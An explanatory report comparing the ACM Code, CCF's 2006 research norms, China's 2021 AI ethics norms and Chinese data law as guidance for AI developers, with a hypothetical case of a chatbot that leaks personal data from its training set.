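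The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM Code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios about topics such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers. For each one, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

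The Code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, developers could either copy company data to a personal drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who had not. Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the university's news service, that keeping a robust code up to date was "an admirable thing for ACM to do", but that the team had found no effect on decisions.

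This is weaker evidence against codes than it may sound. The comparison group had also been told that their company cared about ethics, so the study tested the Code against a general appeal to ethics. The sample was small. In the scenario on user data, 8 of 29 students shown the Code chose the first answer, compared with 15 of 34 who were not, and even that gap was not statistically significant. McNamara and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured what people said they would do. They did not test a code that an employer or society teaches over months and backs with penalties.

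One result suggests that examples may work better than principles. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, while students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to write it. But students who follow the news may differ from the others in other ways, and only one professional mentioned the scandal.

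Earlier research on the effect of ethics codes is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite a study of information systems employees, in which codes did little to prevent computer misuse.

In *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) argue that codes for software engineers might fail because they list abstract values without settling what to do in a particular case. They say engineers may then pick the values that suit them, or decide by gut feeling and justify the decision afterwards. Their argument is conceptual and includes no new experiment. They want development teams to discuss ethical questions as part of their ordinary work. Their criticism applies better to the ACM Code than to CCF's 2006 norms,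 which set a four-year ban for double submission, a rule authors can follow without weighing values.

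## What the rules mean for people who build AI

CCF has no known rule specifically for AI. Its 2006 norms cover only academic work, and it is unknown whether the professional code has an AI clause. A brief news search found no CCF statement from 2025 or 2026 on AI ethics or AI use in papers and reviews, but CCF may well have issued one. People who build AI in China can find much more detailed guidance in state documents.

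### Papers, data and reviews

The 2006 norms still cover much of what an AI researcher does. For example, Article 4 applies to an author who invents measurements to support a desired conclusion, with or without a chatbot.

Article 5 may matter more in AI research, because it also covers how people evaluate their own work. A team that tested its model on ten benchmarks and published only the three best scores would arguably breach it. So would a team that knew the test questions had been in the training data and didn't disclose it.

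The norms are less useful on AI-written text. Article 3 bans plagiarism, but a passage from a language model may have no other human author. A researcher who had a model write most of a paper and didn't disclose it would probably not breach the article unless the model had reproduced someone's work. A reviewer who submitted a chatbot's assessment without reading the paper would be more likely to breach the norms, because Article 5 requires reviewers to know the material. The norms don't address whether a reviewer may upload an unpublished manuscript to an outside AI service.

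Newer Chinese research rules are much more explicit about AI. *中国社会科学院：严禁10类AI辅助科研行为* (王, 2026) reports that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released trial rules on AI in research on 10 July 2026. The 37 articles list 11 acceptable uses, such as assessing topics and designing studies, and ten bans. Researchers must not hide or misstate their use of AI, let it replace their research entirely, give it secret data, or use it to mass-produce template opinions for peer review. These are the Academy's rules, not CCF's, but CCF could cover the same issues by adding a few articles.

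The science ministry also published guidelines on responsible research in December 2023. Their topics include data management, authorship, peer review and ethics review, according to China Kompetenzzentrum's *Chinese MoST*, a page from the University of Würzburg.

### The 2021 AI norms

CCF planned the professional code partly for engineers who build products and never publish. An AI company could easily count as both a research institution and a product provider, the two kinds of organisation CCF had in mind.

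The closest Chinese document with a known text is the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2021 AI norms), which a national expert committee issued on 25 September 2021. Article 2 applies them to individuals, companies and other institutions that manage, develop, supply or use AI. "Management" includes making policy and regulations, so the norms cover officials as well as engineers.

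Article 3 sets six basic requirements:

- improve human well-being;
- promote fairness and justice;
- protect privacy and security;
- keep AI controllable and trustworthy;
- strengthen responsibility; and
- improve people's understanding of ethics.

Most of these requirements have counterparts in the ACM Code. The requirement on control is more specific to AI, and the ACM Code has no comparable clause. People must be able to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or stop an AI system at any time. Under the requirement on responsibility, humans are ultimately responsible and must not avoid reviews of their conduct.

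One difficulty for CCF's drafters was how to combine universal values with specifically Chinese ones. Under the first requirement, people must follow both the common values of humanity and the ethics of their country or region, but it doesn't explain what to do if the two conflict.

Articles 5 to 22 contain 18 more specific norms.

| Activity | What it includes | Specific norms |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Strategy, regulation, standards, resources and oversight | Adapt governance as AI develops; set an example; use power properly; prevent risks; be inclusive and open (Arts. 5–9) |
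| Research and development | Scientific research, technical development and product development | Exercise self-restraint; improve data quality; make systems safer and more transparent; avoid bias (Arts. 10–13) |
| Supply | Production, operation and sales | Respect market rules; control quality; protect users' rights; prepare for emergencies (Arts. 14–17) |
| Use | Purchase, consumption and operation | Use AI in good faith; avoid misuse; do not use it illegally or maliciously; report problems; learn the necessary skills (Arts. 18–22) |

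Some of these rules set long-term goals. Under Article 12, for example, researchers should "gradually" (逐步) make their systems verifiable, auditable and predictable. Other rules are firmer. Article 15 forbids suppliers to sell or provide products below quality standards, and Article 16 requires them to tell users clearly when a product uses AI and what its limits are.

The 2021 AI norms have no penalties or complaints procedure, and the expert committee presents them as guidance. Article 24 lets companies, universities and societies write more specific norms based on them. CCF could therefore write its own AI rules this way, but there is no evidence that it has.

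### ACM's rule on machine learning

The ACM Code mentions machine learning only once in its principles and guidance, in principle 2.5. Professionals should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine-learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess them often as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. They must also report any issue that could create a major risk.

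Read strictly, this applies to nearly every large language model, since developers can't foresee everything users will do with one. But ACM doesn't specify how often the reassessment should happen or who should do it, so a company could decide a yearly internal check was enough.

The 2021 AI norms come fairly close to this principle. Article 17 requires suppliers to monitor their systems, respond to users' feedback and guard against systemic failures. But the norms make predictability a goal, while ACM requires it for release unless the developers keep reassessing the risks. ACM's version is better for a developer deciding whether to launch, because it can rule out a launch.

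*防风险，AI要有伦理边界* (王, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese current-affairs magazine, similarly argues that AI's ethical risks call for more caution as the technology becomes more autonomous and more deeply embedded in society.

### What the law adds

Chinese law binds AI companies whether or not their staff belong to CCF. The main statute on personal data is the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. It requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for handling personal data and to protect the data from leaks. As passed, the law allows regulators to fine organisations up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations.

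Interim measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer such services to the public in China. These companies must use training data from lawful sources, and they need consent or another legal basis if it includes personal data. The measures exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

Under trial measures in force since December 2023, organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas have a separate duty to set up an ethics review committee. The industry ministry has since started a pilot plan for AI ethics review and related services, according to Xinhua, the state news agency (*人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动*). By August 2026 the ministry was organising this work in several cities, Beijing News reported (*工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, 2026). The pilot doesn't in itself create a duty for every developer.

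Interim measures on human-like AI interaction took effect in July 2026, China.com.cn (2026) reported in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. They are relevant to developers of AI companions.

Some official documents about AI ethics are not binding. The ethics guidelines for developing intelligent robots, reported on 1 December in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (Southcn, 2026), are called guidance (指引). The International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, calls on countries to manage risks by category and level and to coordinate their policies, according to *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (Xinhua, 2026). The plan puts no legal duty on individual engineers.

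### An illustration: a model that reveals personal data

Suppose an engineer is testing a chatbot a week before its release in China. Certain prompts make it print the real names, phone numbers and medical details of people whose records were in its training data. The manager wants to release it on schedule.

CCF's documented rules would not help much, because the 2006 norms have no clause on personal data or product release. They would apply only if the team also published a paper about the model. The team would then breach Article 4 if it deliberately altered the test results to show that the model protected privacy, and would probably breach Article 5 if it left the leak out of its evaluation. The professional code may cover the release itself, but nobody can tell without its text.

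The ACM Code requires much more of the engineer. Principle 1.6 requires professionals to protect personal data from accidental disclosure and to understand where it came from. Under principles 1.2 and 2.5, the engineer must check how serious the problem is and report it, and may need to report it outside the company if its leaders do nothing. Under principle 2.9, not implementing the system may be the best option where harm is predictable.

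Principle 1.7 allows the engineer to disclose confidential information that is evidence of a violation, but only to appropriate authorities. Posting the leaked records online to embarrass the company would therefore breach the Code and harm the same people again. ACM does not specify which authority to contact, how long to wait for the manager to act, or how rare a leak must be before release is acceptable.

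The 2021 AI norms put more of the responsibility on the company. Article 3 forbids leaking personal information, and Article 11 requires developers to follow data law when they collect, store and use data. Under Article 15, suppliers must prevent design defects from harming users' privacy. This may not cover people in the training data who never used the chatbot, though Article 3 would still protect them. Article 17 requires suppliers to prepare emergency procedures and plans for compensating losses.

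The AI norms include no guidance for an engineer whose manager ignores a warning. The nearest clause is Article 21, on reporting security flaws, but it covers flaws that people find while using AI products.

The law places firmer duties on the company. The company would need a legal basis for having used the records at all, and medical details are sensitive information, which requires stricter protection. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires an organisation to take immediate steps to remedy a leak that has happened or may happen, and to notify the regulator. It must also notify the people affected, unless its measures effectively prevent harm. It is less clear whether this applies to a fault found in internal testing, when nobody outside has seen the data. Releasing the chatbot without fixing it would make the company's legal position much worse.

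Article 65 of the law allows engineers, like anyone else, to report unlawful handling of personal data to the regulator but does not require it, whereas ACM makes reporting a duty. A professional code from CCF could help by telling members when they should report a problem and to whom.

### How a member of the ethics committee taught the subject

Li Chao's 2022 course gives some idea of how one member of the ethics committee taught computer ethics, but it does not show what the committee thought or how Chinese universities generally teach the subject.

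Li's course outline covered eight technologies, starting with AI. The sample question for AI was whether it can be fair and impartial, and the one for big data was whether collecting people's data should require their consent. Li worried that lectures on computer ethics alone would turn into empty preaching about norms and responsibilities, so students studied classical ethics before cases. One homework task was an essay on a famous musical. For the term paper, which counted for 60% of the mark, groups of three took a technology news story from that year and discussed what ethical norms computing practitioners should follow.

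In the lecture on guiding frameworks, Li tested a well-known set of principles by Richard Mason, who argued in 1986 that the main ethical issues of the information age were privacy, accuracy, property and access. Li pointed out that the principles give little guidance to someone developing information systems for weapons and overlook many of the problems of remote work.

Li concluded that anyone using an incomplete code should be clear about which field or problem it covers, watch for people who misuse it, and remember that it cannot replace careful ethical thought. The first point applies directly to CCF's 2006 norms, because an engineer could follow them perfectly and still release the leaking chatbot.

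Li also gave students a list of questions to ask about an action, including whether they would want to hide it from anyone. The manager in the illustration would presumably want to hide the leak from the people whose medical details the chatbot prints.
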